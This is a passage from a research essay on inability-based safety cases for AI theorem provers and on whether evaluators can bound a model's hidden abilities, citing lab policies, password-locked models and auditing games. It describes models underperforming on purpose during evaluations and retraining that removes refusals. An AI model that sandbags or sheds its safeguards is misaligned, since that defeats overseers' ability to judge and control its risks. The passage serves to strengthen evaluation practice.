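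An upper limit on a prover's hidden abilities matters most when the prover was built from a private model more capable than any public one. A developer might want to release such a prover because it seems narrow, but a little retraining might bring back some of the starting model's abilities, which people outside the company could not otherwise access. The developer would need to test what retraining recovers, because the gap between the prover and its starting model is a poor measure of this risk.

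### How developers argue from inability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. An inability argument is a safety case, or part of one, which claims that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if nobody tried to stop it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this as the main argument developers relied on at the time, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks.

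*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out the usual steps. A red team lists strategies a model could use to do harm. It then designs simpler proxy tasks that the model would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies. The developer then shows that the model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.

The argument also assumes that fine-tuning reliably brings out the model's ability on the proxy tasks, an assumption the password experiments test. It further assumes that the red team is about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the system's users and the system itself, and that the model stays incapable when people modify it or it learns during use. The last assumption is especially hard to defend for provers with public weights.

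Some arguments that a system is unable to do something only show that it is disinclined to. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the claim is that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies it, and the evidence is that safety training makes it refuse in the tested scenarios. But modification can remove refusals. Wallace and colleagues used further RL to reduce gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. A prover that answers every request in Lean would be a similar case if a little retraining could stop it from doing so.

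Developers' policies have also relied on what models cannot do. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explains that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. Under the framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

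OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", according to AI Lab Watch's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. AI Lab Watch objects that the whole point of such evaluations is to find an upper limit. Both positions are reasonable, because a test does measure only a lower bound, but a decision to release a model requires some idea of how much higher its ability might be.

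Developers use safety margins to cover that difference. One kind is a warning level set below the level that would cause concern. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Google DeepMind's policy and the first version of Anthropic's both include a "safety buffer", a gap between the early signs of a dangerous ability and the ability itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that developers need such a gap because they can't run evaluations constantly. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has shown how wide the gap is, and that the early signs might appear at the same time as the dangerous ability.

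A margin can also be applied to the score. If a model may be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the underperformance or a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would otherwise have scored. Evaluators could use both ideas when testing a prover, for example by treating success on three-step plans as a warning about ten-step plans, and by testing with ten times the retraining budget a likely user would have.

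Inability arguments are becoming harder to make for the strongest general models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The wording reflects a cautious rule that a developer must act when it can't rule out an ability, even without proof that the model has it.

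Anthropic's policy has moved away from fixed capability levels. The first version required protections at each level, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and does not specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed one. For AI systems that might sabotage important work, it allows an early argument to rest heavily on the model's limitations. Once the risk becomes harder to rule out, it calls for monitoring, restrictions and evidence about what the model is inclined to do.

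This matches a prediction in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that inability arguments would come first and lose importance as models crossed dangerous thresholds. These arguments may hold longest for narrow models such as provers, provided that someone runs the tests.

### Whether anyone can show that an ability is absent

Critics can object that this standard is impossible to meet. If every failure might be the evaluator's fault, no amount of testing could establish that a prover lacks an ability, and developers would have little reason to test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) discusses a version of this problem, what anyone learns from a red team that finds nothing, and quotes Carl Sagan's line that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence".

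Taken literally, the line is too strong. A failed search is evidence of absence to the extent that the search would probably have succeeded if there had been something to find. Let h be the probability, before testing, that a prover has an ability within reach of the budget, and let d be the probability that the evaluator's methods would find it if so. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the prover has the ability is

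h(1 − d) / (1 − hd)

If h is 50% and d is 95%, this comes to about 5%. If d is only 22%, it comes to 44%, so the search has barely changed the estimate.

Tests on models with known hidden abilities can be used to estimate d. If a method succeeds on all n such models, the evaluator can be 95% confident that d is at least 0.05^(1/n). Success on two models, roughly the number in the final round of the auditing game by Taylor and colleagues, gives a lower bound of only 22%. A lower bound of 95% would require 59 successes out of 59. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistical guarantees.

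Those models would also have to resemble real provers. A better set would contain general models trained heavily on Lean after researchers had confirmed that they could plan, call tools or hold a conversation. But researchers would not know in advance which of these abilities the training had erased. Password-locked models avoid that uncertainty. Using both kinds and reporting d for each would be a sensible compromise.

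No test can show that a prover could never persuade anyone under any prompt or after any training. A claim limited to a stated budget can be tested, because a better prompt found within that budget would disprove it. Such a claim deserves more confidence if it has survived several serious attempts by people trying to disprove it than if only the prover's developer has tested it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument for misuse, in principle, as long as evaluators are better than attackers at eliciting dangerous abilities. They add that evaluators lose that advantage when the weights are public, because attackers can then do everything the evaluators can. Elicitation methods also keep improving after a model's release, so a limit needs to specify a date as well as a budget. If someone shows that the limit was too low, a developer can restrict a model that it hosts, but it can't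 recall a prover that thousands of people have downloaded.
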